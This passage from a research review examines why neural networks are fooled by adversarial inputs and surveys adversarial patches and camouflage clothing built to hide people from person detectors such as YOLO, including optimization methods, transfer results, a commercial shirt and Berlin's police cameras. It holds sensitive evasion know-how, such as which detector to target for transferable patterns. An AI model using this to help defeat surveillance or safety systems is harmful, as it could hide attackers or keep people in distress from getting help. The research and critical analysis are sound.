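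They also tested whether training networks on handwritten digits with random noise added would protect them from attack, but it hardly did. The networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by tracking how a network's output changes along a straight line from a normal picture to its attacked version. The output bent significantly more often in that direction than in a random one, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account. The result does rule out the strict version, but a line with many bends can still fall steadily, so adding up small changes may still work as an approximation. The account also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

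### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are sensitive to faint patterns because those patterns help to predict the right answer. They define a feature as anything a network can measure in a picture *x*. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature *f* is useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this stays true after an attacker makes the worst small change δ allowed, so that E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] is also above zero. Ears on a cat are useful and robust. A faint regularity in the fur might be just as useful but not robust, since a tiny change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, so it does not favour the ears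 over the fur.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10. The researchers added a faint computed pattern to each training picture that made an ordinary network mistake it for something else, then changed the label to match the mistake. In one version the new label followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for instance, was labelled "frog". To a person, this collection looks entirely mislabelled.

The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A network that had learned from what people see in the training pictures would have labelled dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. Only the faint pattern connected those pictures to correct answers, so it must have contained features that help a network recognise real frogs. When the researchers chose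 the new labels at random instead, the score was 63.3%.

This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint regularities, so a pattern that exploits them will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures, and attacks transferred most often to the types that learned most from those pictures.

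Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the faint patterns might contain weak traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple model that could use only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the pictures with random labels, well above guessing, so leakage partly explains the earlier result on those pictures. On the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, below guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

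In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that contained no useful features. His program searched for noise that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, kept giving the right answer. The noise fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with this noise, the resulting network got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. In a separate demonstration, he trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The task has no subtle features to exploit, yet once the network had memorized the wrong labels, a tiny change to each pixel could flip almost any answer.

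Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that every attack uses useful features. They argued that as long as some attacks do, fixing a network's accidental flaws won't end the problem. They added that Nakkiran's noise didn't transfer and that a new network learned nothing from it, as their theory would predict.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, to calling non-robust features "useful". They trained networks by methods that don't rely on labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. With pictures containing only the non-robust features of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell, in the worst case, to 31% of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. For robust features the worst case was 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts,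 useful for labelling pictures and for little else. Person detectors also learn from labels, so this finding affects what we should call the features more than it affects the danger they pose.

A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They filtered the non-robust features out of the training pictures and reported that ordinary training then produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a common attack strength, their network got only 2.0% of pictures right, against 61.6% for one trained on attacked pictures. Some non-robust features had evidently survived the filtering.

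Crawford and colleagues also measured how often attacks use features of the data and how often they exploit quirks of a single network. They trained four more copies of the network under attack and classified an attack as using features if it changed the copies' answers too, and as exploiting a quirk if it didn't. A sizeable share of successful attacks exploited quirks when the noise was very faint, but most used features when it was stronger.

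### Too many features for the space

A newer explanation is based on how networks store what they have learned. ResNet-18, a common classifier, reduces each picture to 512 numbers and uses them to distinguish 1,000 categories. Each category can be treated as a direction in a space with 512 dimensions. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some categories must overlap, and pushing the network towards one also nudges it towards or away from others. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In normal pictures few features are active at once, so the side effects stay small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, chosen so that their side effects all push the same way and add up, much as in the example of the 10,000 pixels.

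Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could use the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging change to an input. A standard program found attacks that pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. The researchers say superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't necessary for it.

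Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks, increasing superposition made them more vulnerable. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and found signs that training against attacks reduces it. They also say the field has no consensus on the mechanism. Their explanation and that of Ilyas and colleagues could both be true, since superposition concerns how networks store features, while Ilyas and colleagues describe which features networks learn.

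### A few pixels changed without limit

Faint noise can change every pixel, but only slightly, while a patch covers a small part of the picture and can change the pixels there by any amount. Suppose a patch covers 200 of the 10,000 pixels in the simple detector, or 2%, and shifts each by 0.5, from mid-grey to black or white. The score moves by 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2, the same as when the attacker shifted every pixel by 0.01.

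Such small areas are also enough to fool real networks, which are more complicated. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches that covered 2% of a picture, none of it on the main object, and made a leading classifier give whatever answer the attacker wanted. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) found that patches mainly affected about 13% of a network's internal features and changed those strongly, while invisible noise changed many features more weakly. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), a patch that can reach only a small part of a network's internal map has to produce abnormally high values there, which a defender can look for.

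The theories about faint noise therefore only partly explain the patch. Ilyas and colleagues were explaining changes that people can't see, but a patch can also use visible features. LaVAN's patches contained fur, eyes and beaks, and one of the KU Leuven patches came to resemble a teddy bear. Visible resemblance doesn't fully explain the patch either, because Brown and colleagues found that a picture of a real toaster was a much weaker attack than their computed sticker.

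The random changes in the loop probably affect which weaknesses a patch can exploit. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures, standard attacks still worked about 95% of the time. With attacks built to exploit the quirks of a single network, the network gave the right answer again in about 86% of cases. A program that tilts and recolours its patch at every step should therefore discard patterns that rely on such quirks. This is an inference from results with small photographs and faint noise, and no one seems to have run the mislabelling experiment with patches and a person detector.

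Faint noise is usually computed for a single picture and covers all of it, including the wall behind the person. A patch is more practical for someone standing in front of a camera, because they can carry it and one print works in many scenes. But the whole effect comes from that one surface, so the holder has to keep it flat, centred and turned towards the camera with both hands.

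## Patterned clothing from 2020 to 2026

Printing a pattern on a shirt frees the wearer's hands, but the 2019 patch works poorly on cloth. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recomputed that patch with its makers' code, printed it on T-shirts and filmed people walking in them. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

A pattern on a T-shirt distorts as the wearer walks, unlike one on a rigid board. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) that a surveillance system may also film the same person with several cameras at different angles and resolutions. Designers of patterned clothing have mostly tackled these problems one at a time.

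### Cloth that folds

Xu and colleagues began by measuring how a shirt moves. They printed a checkerboard on one, filmed someone walking in it, and had a program find up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame. Comparing two frames shows how far each corner has moved. To work out the movement of all the points in between, they used a thin plate spline, a formula that resembles the bending of a thin metal sheet pinned at the corners. For a point at position (φ, ψ), the sideways movement is

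Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r,

where rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole cloth evenly, and the sum adds local bending. The program chooses the numbers a and c so that every corner lands where the film shows it, and then does the same for vertical movement.

The researchers added these recorded distortions to the random changes in the 2019 optimization loop, which made it favour patterns that still work when the fabric folds. They also printed 960 colour samples on a shirt to learn how each colour would look on camera, so the program could use the colours of the finished garment.

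In filmed tests, the resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames, compared with 37% for a version computed without accounting for folding. In digital tests, the success rates were 74% and 48%. A digital frame counted as a success only if YOLOv2 missed the wearer but detected a person in ordinary clothes in the same picture. This excluded frames where the detector was failing anyway.

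However, the detection threshold was 0.7, far above Ultralytics' default of 0.25, which made misses more likely. The shirt worked well only when the wearer was within about 4 metres of the camera and turned no more than about 20 degrees from it. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down, which creases and covers the shirt, cut the success rate to 32%.

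### Views from the side and back

A camera to one side of the wearer captures only a strip of a patch on the chest. Covering the garment with copies of the patch helps only partly, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies and perhaps no complete one. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) pasted the whole 2019 patch onto people in the Inria photographs, which lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 35.2%. Random cut-outs from a sheet of repeated patches lowered it only to 82.7%.

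Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wanted a texture that would fool a detector whichever piece was cut from it. They tried computing one big sheet and testing a different random piece of it at each step, but this became less effective as the sheet grew. The detector's average precision rose from 60.6% with a sheet 300 pixels square to 85.5% with one 900 pixels square.

Their solution, AdvTexture, has two stages. They first train a small network to turn a grid of random numbers into a pattern. The network performs the same operations at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger sheet with the same kind of pattern throughout. They then keep the network fixed and search for the best small block of input numbers, which they repeat to cover as much cloth as they need. During the search, a cut-out that runs off one edge of the block continues at the opposite edge, so the program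 also tests pieces that straddle the joins between repeats. Random cut-outs from the finished texture lowered average precision to 36.2%, almost as far as the whole 2019 patch did.

A tailor made the printed polyester into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the result does not depend on one favourable threshold. The T-shirt scored 74.3% against YOLOv2, compared with 8.7% for a texture of random colours. It almost always worked from the front and back but was less effective from the sides, where less cloth is visible. The amount of cloth also explains why a dress reached 89.3% and a skirt only 28.7%. The T-shirt's rate fell with distance, from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at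 7 metres.

Such results can depend heavily on the size of the person in the picture. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects, and the training photographs contained mostly people of medium size, so the pattern probably worked mainly against the medium branch. The people in the test films were outside that branch's range. When the researchers shrank the films by half before giving them to YOLOv3, the pattern scored 70.1%, but an intruder wearing it could not resize a security camera's footage.

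### Patterns that pass for ordinary camouflage

AdvTexture is garish enough that a guard would notice it. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced AdvCaT, which is limited to patterns that look like the camouflage sold in ordinary shops. Volunteers rated AdvCaT clothes as much more natural than earlier adversarial clothing and close to everyday wear.

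Camouflage of this type consists of irregular patches in a few fixed colours. The program scatters coloured control points over the cloth, and each pixel tends to take the colour of the points nearest to it. Moving the points changes the shapes of the patches. Optimization requires small changes to have small effects, but a pixel that simply takes the nearest colour either stays the same or flips. The researchers therefore used probabilities. Each control point gives its colour a weight of e^(−*d*/α) at a pixel *d* away, and the colour's share of the total weight is its probability. If a green point is 10 units from a pixel, a brown one is 20 units away and α is 10, the weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the pixel has a 73% chance of being green. With α at 2, the chance is over 99%. A technique called Gumbel-softmax then turns these probabilities into nearly pure colours while still letting the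 program calculate which way to move each point.

Hu and colleagues replaced flat photographs with a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, which their program could draw from any side. It drew the model most often from the angles at which the detector still found it. Pieces of a T-shirt that will be sewn together lie far apart on the flat sheet sent to the printer, so distorting that sheet directly would push colours from the back onto a sleeve. The program instead calculated distortions on a second map, which keeps neighbouring points on the body next to each other, and then transferred the colours to the printable sheet.

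AdvCaT's developers computed clothing patterns to evade YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a transformer detector, had the clothes made, and reported high success rates at several viewing angles. Later teams have got very different results with AdvCaT.

### AdvTiles

Twelve researchers designed the AdvTiles camouflage of August 2026, which this report cited earlier to show how much distance and viewing angle matter. Eight of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, the research academy of China's armed forces. Others come from Sun Yat-sen, Shenzhen, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities.

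Wang and colleagues argue that AdvCaT's control points give too little control over fine detail. Their program builds the texture from 76 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide. It can shift the coloured areas within a tile, make their borders sharper or more ragged, and change their relative sizes. Each edge of a tile has a label, and the labels should match where two tiles meet, as in dominoes.

The program must choose a tile for each cell of a grid, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a colour for a pixel. It scores each candidate tile and converts the scores into shares. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, ignoring the random noise the program adds to keep trying alternatives. Only the winning tile appears in the picture, but when the program calculates how to improve the layout, it treats the cell as a blend of all the tiles in proportion to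 their shares, so the losing tiles' scores change too. A setting called the temperature falls during the optimization, and the leading tile's share grows. At half the starting temperature, the leading tile's share in this example would be 87%.

The program then puts the texture on a 3D person made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Only the clothing changes. The researchers placed this person on 912 street photographs from a driving dataset, each in four versions altered to show sun, rain, dusk or night. They kept a third of the resulting 3,648 pictures for testing. The detector scores each training picture, and the program changes the tiles to lower the score of the box that best fits the person. Three smaller penalties discourage mismatched edges, visible seams and overuse of a few tiles.

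The table shows the ASR against YOLOv5 in digital tests. AdvReal, which appears in it, is another patch from 2026.

| Pattern | As a patch or original design | Repeated over all the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 12.8% | |
| 2019 patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT | 73.6% | |
| AdvTiles | 97.5% | |

AdvTiles beat AdvCaT, the pattern it most resembles, by about 24 points. But its lead over AdvTexture and AdvReal nearly disappears when those patterns also cover all the clothing. The remaining differences are smaller than AdvTexture's reported variation of ±1.3 points. The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for AdvTexture, which was designed to cover a whole garment. AdvTiles therefore improves on these two by looking like camouflage while working about as well. The main text includes pictures as evidence that the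 pattern looks natural, but no volunteer ratings like those for AdvCaT.

A detector can also have low recall and still draw "person" boxes in the wrong places. With AdvTiles, YOLOv5's recall was 2.5% and its precision 24.8%. If each of the 1,216 test pictures shows one person, YOLOv5 found about 30 of them and drew roughly 90 boxes that counted as wrong. The same calculation gives about 370 wrong boxes for the repeated AdvReal pattern. Some of the wrong boxes may have been on the wearer but too badly placed to count, and they would still have prompted a guard to look at the screen.

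### Distance and side views

| Distance | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

AdvTiles stays effective up to 6 metres and then weakens quickly. At 9 metres, its advantage over random camouflage has shrunk from 79 points to 29, and AdvCaT does slightly worse than random camouflage. The five AdvTiles figures average 83.2%, so the 97.5% in the main test probably comes mostly from closer views. Nine metres is a short distance for a street camera. The researchers shrank every picture to 416 pixels. A detector that works on larger pictures would have more detail of both the person and the pattern, and these tests don't show which would matter more.

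AdvTiles had a success rate above 95% from all six horizontal angles, including the side views where the T-shirt had failed. However, YOLOv5 also missed the rendered person in random camouflage in almost half of the side views, compared with 24% from the front. When the researchers filmed real people, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect at any angle. The rendered person may be harder to detect than a real one, which would inflate the success rates of all the patterns in the digital tests. This is only a possibility, because the patterns and distances may also differ between the two tests. A rendered person in plain clothes would have been a useful control.

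The filmed tests were more encouraging. The designers had the clothes made and compared people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles had a success rate above 90% at most angles around the full circle, while AdvCaT's varied widely. The main text does not give the number of wearers or frames, or the threshold, so the 90% is hard to compare with AdvTexture's 74.3%, which came from 192 frames.

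### Cameras on drones

A drone's camera sees people from above and at constantly changing sizes. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents camouflage designed for this case and describes hiding military personnel from automatic detection as a purpose. An image generator produces the texture from a written prompt such as "trunk", and a 3D model shows it on people in many poses. One penalty keeps the colours close to standard military shades such as jungle green and desert yellow, and another keeps local contrast within the range of real camouflage.

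Most earlier programs lowered the detector's score. This program minimizes the intersection over union (IoU) between the person and the best-placed "person" box above the threshold. The researchers reason that a well-placed box reveals the person even if its score is modest.

In digital tests the pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN in 93.0% of cases at a confidence threshold of 0.5. When the person's size was not varied during training, the figure was 59.0%. Any "person" box with an IoU of at least 0.1 counted as a detection, which made the test stricter than the usual 0.5 rule. Switching to 0.5 barely changed the result, so the detector had mostly stopped drawing boxes on the wearer. AdvTexture's success rate, by contrast, was 12.1% at an IoU of 0.1 and 62.2% at 0.5. In about half of the pictures, then, Faster R-CNN still drew a loose box on the wearer, but the 0.5 rule would count that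 person as hidden.

The training views came from only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 50 metres away across the ground is about 16 metres higher than the person. The tests do not cover a drone hovering overhead, which would see mainly hair and shoulders, where there is little cloth to carry a pattern. The researchers had a long-sleeved shirt and trousers printed and filmed one wearer from a drone outdoors. They report that the clothes worked against five detectors at varying distances, angles and poses. Their evidence that the pattern blends in is a colour-similarity score, which the colour and contrast penalties raised from 64% to 75%. This score does not measure whether people find the wearer harder to spot.

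### Transfer between detectors

Each of these patterns is computed against a particular detector, and an intruder usually doesn't know which one a camera uses. A T-shirt pattern computed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN scored only 10% to 13% against the other. Xu and colleagues then computed a single pattern for both. When they gave the detectors equal weight, the pattern scored 60% against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN, because the program improved the pattern mostly against YOLOv2, which was easier to fool. When the program shifted weight towards whichever detector the pattern was fooling less, the scores were 53% and 47%. Patterns computed for one detector scored higher, at 74% for YOLOv2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN.

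How well AdvTexture's patterns transferred between detectors depended heavily on which detector they were computed on. The T-shirt pattern computed on YOLOv2 scored 52.6% against YOLOv3 but zero against Faster R-CNN, while the one computed on Faster R-CNN scored 61.7% against YOLOv2. VFACamou's Faster R-CNN pattern also transferred better than its YOLOv8 pattern. It scored 66.1% against YOLOv8, about the same as the YOLOv8 pattern itself, and 56.3% against YOLOv9. The YOLOv8 pattern scored only 13.6% against YOLOv9, and an earlier method did better against that detector and several others. These two studies suggest that someone who doesn't know which detector they will face would do better to compute the pattern on Faster R-CNN, though neither study explains why.

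Wang and colleagues had more success with a pattern computed using YOLOv8. It scored 75.8% against YOLOv5 and 63.2% against YOLO26, which had been out for only about seven months. A pattern can therefore work against a detector that its designers did not use to compute it. It is uncertain how much of the 63.2% is due to the pattern, because the main text does not include YOLO26's miss rate for the same rendered person in random camouflage.

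*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, went back to a patch, called TriPatch, which attacks three stages of detection at once. One part of its formula lowers the scores of "person" boxes, another moves the boxes off the person, and the third targets non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that deletes duplicate boxes. The paper argues that the remaining boxes will then delete one another, but NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box, so the third part cannot make a person disappear on its own.

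The researchers measured average precision, counting each detector's results on the unaltered pictures as 100%. A patch computed for YOLOv5 cut that detector's precision on Inria to 6.2%. When patches computed for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN were each tested on the other detector, precision fell to 10.2% in one case and 32.2% in the other, but the paper's text and table differ on which detector was the target in each case. The paper's statement that the patches work better on Inria than on COCO also conflicts with its table, in which precision fell further on COCO in 55 of 64 pairings. The paper therefore gives no good reason to suspect that Inria's plain backgrounds made the 2019 patch look more effective than it was.

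In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. The researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles and reported high success rates. However, the greatest distance was 1.5 metres, and most cameras other than doorbell cameras film people from farther away.

### Why the success rates don't line up

| Pattern | Test | Detector | What counts as detected | Result |
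|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt, Xu and colleagues | Film of people walking | YOLOv2 | Score of 0.7 | 57% missed |
| AdvTexture T-shirt, Hu and colleagues | Film of people turning at 2 m | YOLOv2 | Average over scores of 0.1 to 0.9, IoU 0.5 | 74.3% missed |
| AdvCaT, retested by Wang and colleagues | Rendered person | YOLOv5 | Score not given in main text | 73.6% missed |
| AdvTiles, Wang and colleagues | Rendered person | YOLOv5 | Score not given in main text | 97.5% missed |
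| VFACamou, Yan and colleagues | Rendered people in many poses | Faster R-CNN | Score of 0.5, IoU 0.1 | 93.0% missed |
| TriPatch | Patch pasted into photographs | YOLOv5 | All scores (average precision) | Precision down to 6.2% |

The lower figures in the rise from 57% to 97.5% come from film and the higher ones from rendered people, so the rise does not necessarily show steady progress. Comparing patterns within a single study avoids that problem but introduces another, because the designers of the new pattern also test its rivals. AdvCaT scored 73.6% against YOLOv5 when Wang and colleagues tested it. When Yan and colleagues tested it, it scored 11.4% against YOLOv8 and 3.6% against Faster R-CNN, a detector that AdvCaT's designers say it can evade.

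Results for the 2019 patch are just as uneven. It was a strong attack in the TriPatch comparison, cutting YOLOv5's average precision to 13.4%, but it did no better than random camouflage on the rendered person in the AdvTiles tests. The TriPatch researchers pasted it flat onto photographs of pedestrians, while the AdvTiles designers put it on a 3D body and viewed it from all sides. Neither result shows how well such a shirt would work for someone wearing it in the street, which would take a test by people who did not design the pattern.

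## A shirt sold to the public in 2026

Jason Koebler, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, tried an adversarial shirt designed by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, though he used Weckert's own equipment. Koebler stood in front of a camera whose software drew a green box around him and labelled him a person. Weckert then handed him the button-down shirt, which was covered in blurry green and pink blobs. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports that the box disappeared whenever he put the shirt in front of him and came back whenever he pulled it away.

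Weckert calls the shirt Digital Camouflage and sells it to the public. It costs $75.60, according to *Βίντεο*, a Greek news report on enikos.gr.

### How Weckert made the pattern

Weckert began with a random pattern, used YOLO to test it on a person, and read the confidence score. He then changed the colours, or rotated or flipped parts of the pattern, and tested it again. He repeated this until the score fell below the detection threshold.

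Described this way, the method needs only the detector's score, so it could work as a black-box attack. But Weckert also told Koebler that he used gradient ascent, which normally requires access to the model. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) adds that he trained the pattern with the open-source system that Hu and colleagues built for their AdvTexture clothing. The shirt's pattern is therefore probably closely related to a known laboratory pattern.

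In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert says he thinks the shirt works because its saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers and its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. He thinks neither would be enough alone. The AdvTexture experiments support his view that colour alone is not enough, since a T-shirt in random colours seldom hid its wearer. Nobody seems to have tested his claim about the outline.

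### What a vanishing box proves

The shirt almost certainly caused the misses in Koebler's demonstration, because the person and the camera stayed the same and the box appeared or disappeared depending on the shirt. Weckert gave the Berlin newspaper taz a similar demonstration in his studio, which it describes in *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin*.

Neither account mentions trying a second garment for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from holding something in front of the chest. Koebler could easily have checked this by holding up an ordinary flowered shirt. Both men also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which avoids most of the folds and side views that made earlier T-shirts fail.

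In Weckert's own video of a public place, the detector marks everyone as a person except the wearer of the shirt. Its detection of the passers-by shows that it was working, but Weckert chose the clip, and his page gives no success rate, distance, threshold or YOLO version. Several pictures on the page are labelled as AI-generated and can't serve as evidence.

Some of the publicity claims more than this. Ars Electronica's festival page, *Digital Camouflage*, advertises a textile that "makes you invisible to AI". An August 2026 announcement on the design site CreativeApplications.Net, also titled *Digital Camouflage*, describes the wearer as "in effect, invisible to the machine". Weckert is more careful on his own page, writing that no pattern can defeat every system under every condition and that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. He told Koebler that he would release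 a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, as fashion houses do each season.

### The cameras at Kottbusser Tor

Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin's Kreuzberg district. The police began operating 30 of them in November 2026. Meier (2026), in *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum*, explains that the software lays a stick figure over each person, turns the figure's movements into numbers and compares them with training data. If the software detects a likely offence, or someone lying on the ground, an alarm sounds at the police station.

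Some stick-figure programs first draw a box around each person and then look for joints inside it, so a shirt that prevented the box would also prevent the stick figure. Other programs look for elbows, knees and heads all over the picture and then assemble them into bodies, and a pattern computed against YOLO might hardly affect them. Nobody has published which kind Berlin uses, and Weckert says he can't claim that the shirt works there.

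He also complains that the manufacturer is secret, but the police have since named the IT company Adesso, according to *Adesso SE baut Verhaltensscanner für die Polizei*, an article on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor* names Staige One, whose largest shareholder is Adesso, as the winner of the contract. Outsiders still can't tell from the company's name which detector it uses, if it uses one at all.

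The police say that the software does not register clothing. They presumably mean that it doesn't record what people wear, but a patterned shirt could still affect whether it detects them. The pixels of a shirt affect YOLO's score for "person", for example, even though YOLO has no category for shirts.

The cameras have 8K resolution, according to *Jetzt beginnt die automatisierte Überwachung*, also on netzpolitik.org, and this could help or hurt the wearer. Earlier shirts stopped working beyond about 7 metres, partly because the camera could no longer capture the pattern. An 8K camera would capture the pattern from farther away, but it would also capture more detail of the wearer, and the software may shrink the picture before analysing it.

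### Protest, privacy and security

Tom Jennissen of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft objects that the cameras do more than make people feel watched. "Everyone is actually being analysed all the time," he says in *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (translated from German). The related software in Mannheim also detects dancing and hugging so that it can tell a punch from a harmless gesture, according to *Verhaltensscanner am Kotti startet noch im Sommer*. Weckert calls this a quiet reversal of the presumption of innocence. He also worries that an alarm for people lying down will send police to the homeless.

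He sees the shirt as a visible sign that not everyone consents to this, and says it is not a tool for evading the police. The Italian company Cap_able knits adversarial patterns into clothes and also tests them on YOLO. In Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, the company similarly describes its aim as giving people a way to choose "no".

The shirt can succeed as a protest even if it fools no police cameras, because other people on the square can see it. It is much less effective as a privacy measure, because the cameras still record the wearer and the shirt leaves the face uncovered. Meier reports that the police store the pictures for up to 28 days and may use them for facial recognition if they become evidence. Officers also see a clear picture when an alarm sounds. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, had said they would see only stick figures, but she had to correct this in October,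 according to taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg*.

Spranger argues that the cameras help police recognize danger earlier and respond faster, which "can save lives under certain circumstances". She told reporters that police had recorded more than 900 offences around the square in twelve months, over 300 of them physical attacks. The police chief, Barbara Slowik Meisel, also expects shorter response times and stresses that the software recognizes movements, not faces. Spranger says in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Die Berliner Polizei setzt auf KI* that a human decides what to do about each alert.

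Their defence of the cameras also implies an objection to the shirt, though they were not answering Weckert. If the shirt works, a wearer who collapses at night may get no help, because the alarm for people lying on the ground may not sound. The cameras may also miss a wearer who attacks someone, and the victim never agreed to the wearer being hidden from them.

The strength of this objection depends on how well the cameras work. In a two-month Hamburg trial of similar technology, the system produced about 1,400 alerts, of which 11 mattered to the police, a precision of 0.8%. It also missed a brawl. Berlin has a different supplier, so these figures may not apply there. Berlin's project manager told Berliner Zeitung he was convinced that the city's system would not produce 1,400 alarms.

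Weckert asks how much a city should trust a system that a piece of fabric can defeat. He has shown this effect only on YOLO, so his argument does not establish that Berlin's system is unreliable, but it does support his demand for testing by outsiders. The parties negotiating Berlin's next government have reached a preliminary agreement under which the police would evaluate the system themselves in 2028.

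### From the screen to the printer

Sceptics argue that adversarial patterns work on a computer and fail once someone prints them. Two studies give this claim some support.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches for five objects and photographed them from half a metre away. They compared YOLOv3's confidence in each object without a patch, with a patch pasted in by computer, and with the same patch printed as a sticker.

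| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The digital patches lowered the mean score by 0.41 and the printed ones by 0.08, about a fifth as much. A different type of patch, tested on Faster R-CNN, kept about a quarter of its effect when printed. YOLOv3 gave the plant a slightly higher confidence score with a sticker on it than without one.

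The researchers used an industrial printer that costs about 35,000 dollars, so cheap printing was not to blame. They found that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but that count includes the slightest change of shade. Even two pictures of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels.

The patches were also weak before anyone printed them. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital versions hid only the cup and the plant. The researchers attacked YOLOv3 using DPatch with its default settings, and its inventors had originally tested it only on digital images. Designers of adversarial clothing usually allow for printing and changing light while they compute the pattern. Biton and colleagues' own remedy goes further by projecting each version of a patch onto the object, photographing it and using the photograph to improve the next version. In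 one test this hid a cup completely from Faster R-CNN, but the object has to stay still.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, examined which conditions weaken a patch. They printed two patches on ordinary paper and tested them in one indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. Their main results are for a patch placed near the objects, which draws YOLOv3's detections away from them.

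In a digital test, this patch lost its effect when it was more than about 400 pixels from the tennis racket in the image. The printed patch tolerated rotations of up to about 40 degrees around two axes but only about 20 degrees around the third. Dim light made little difference. The printed patch stopped working when very bright light overexposed the picture, but the digital copy was unaffected.

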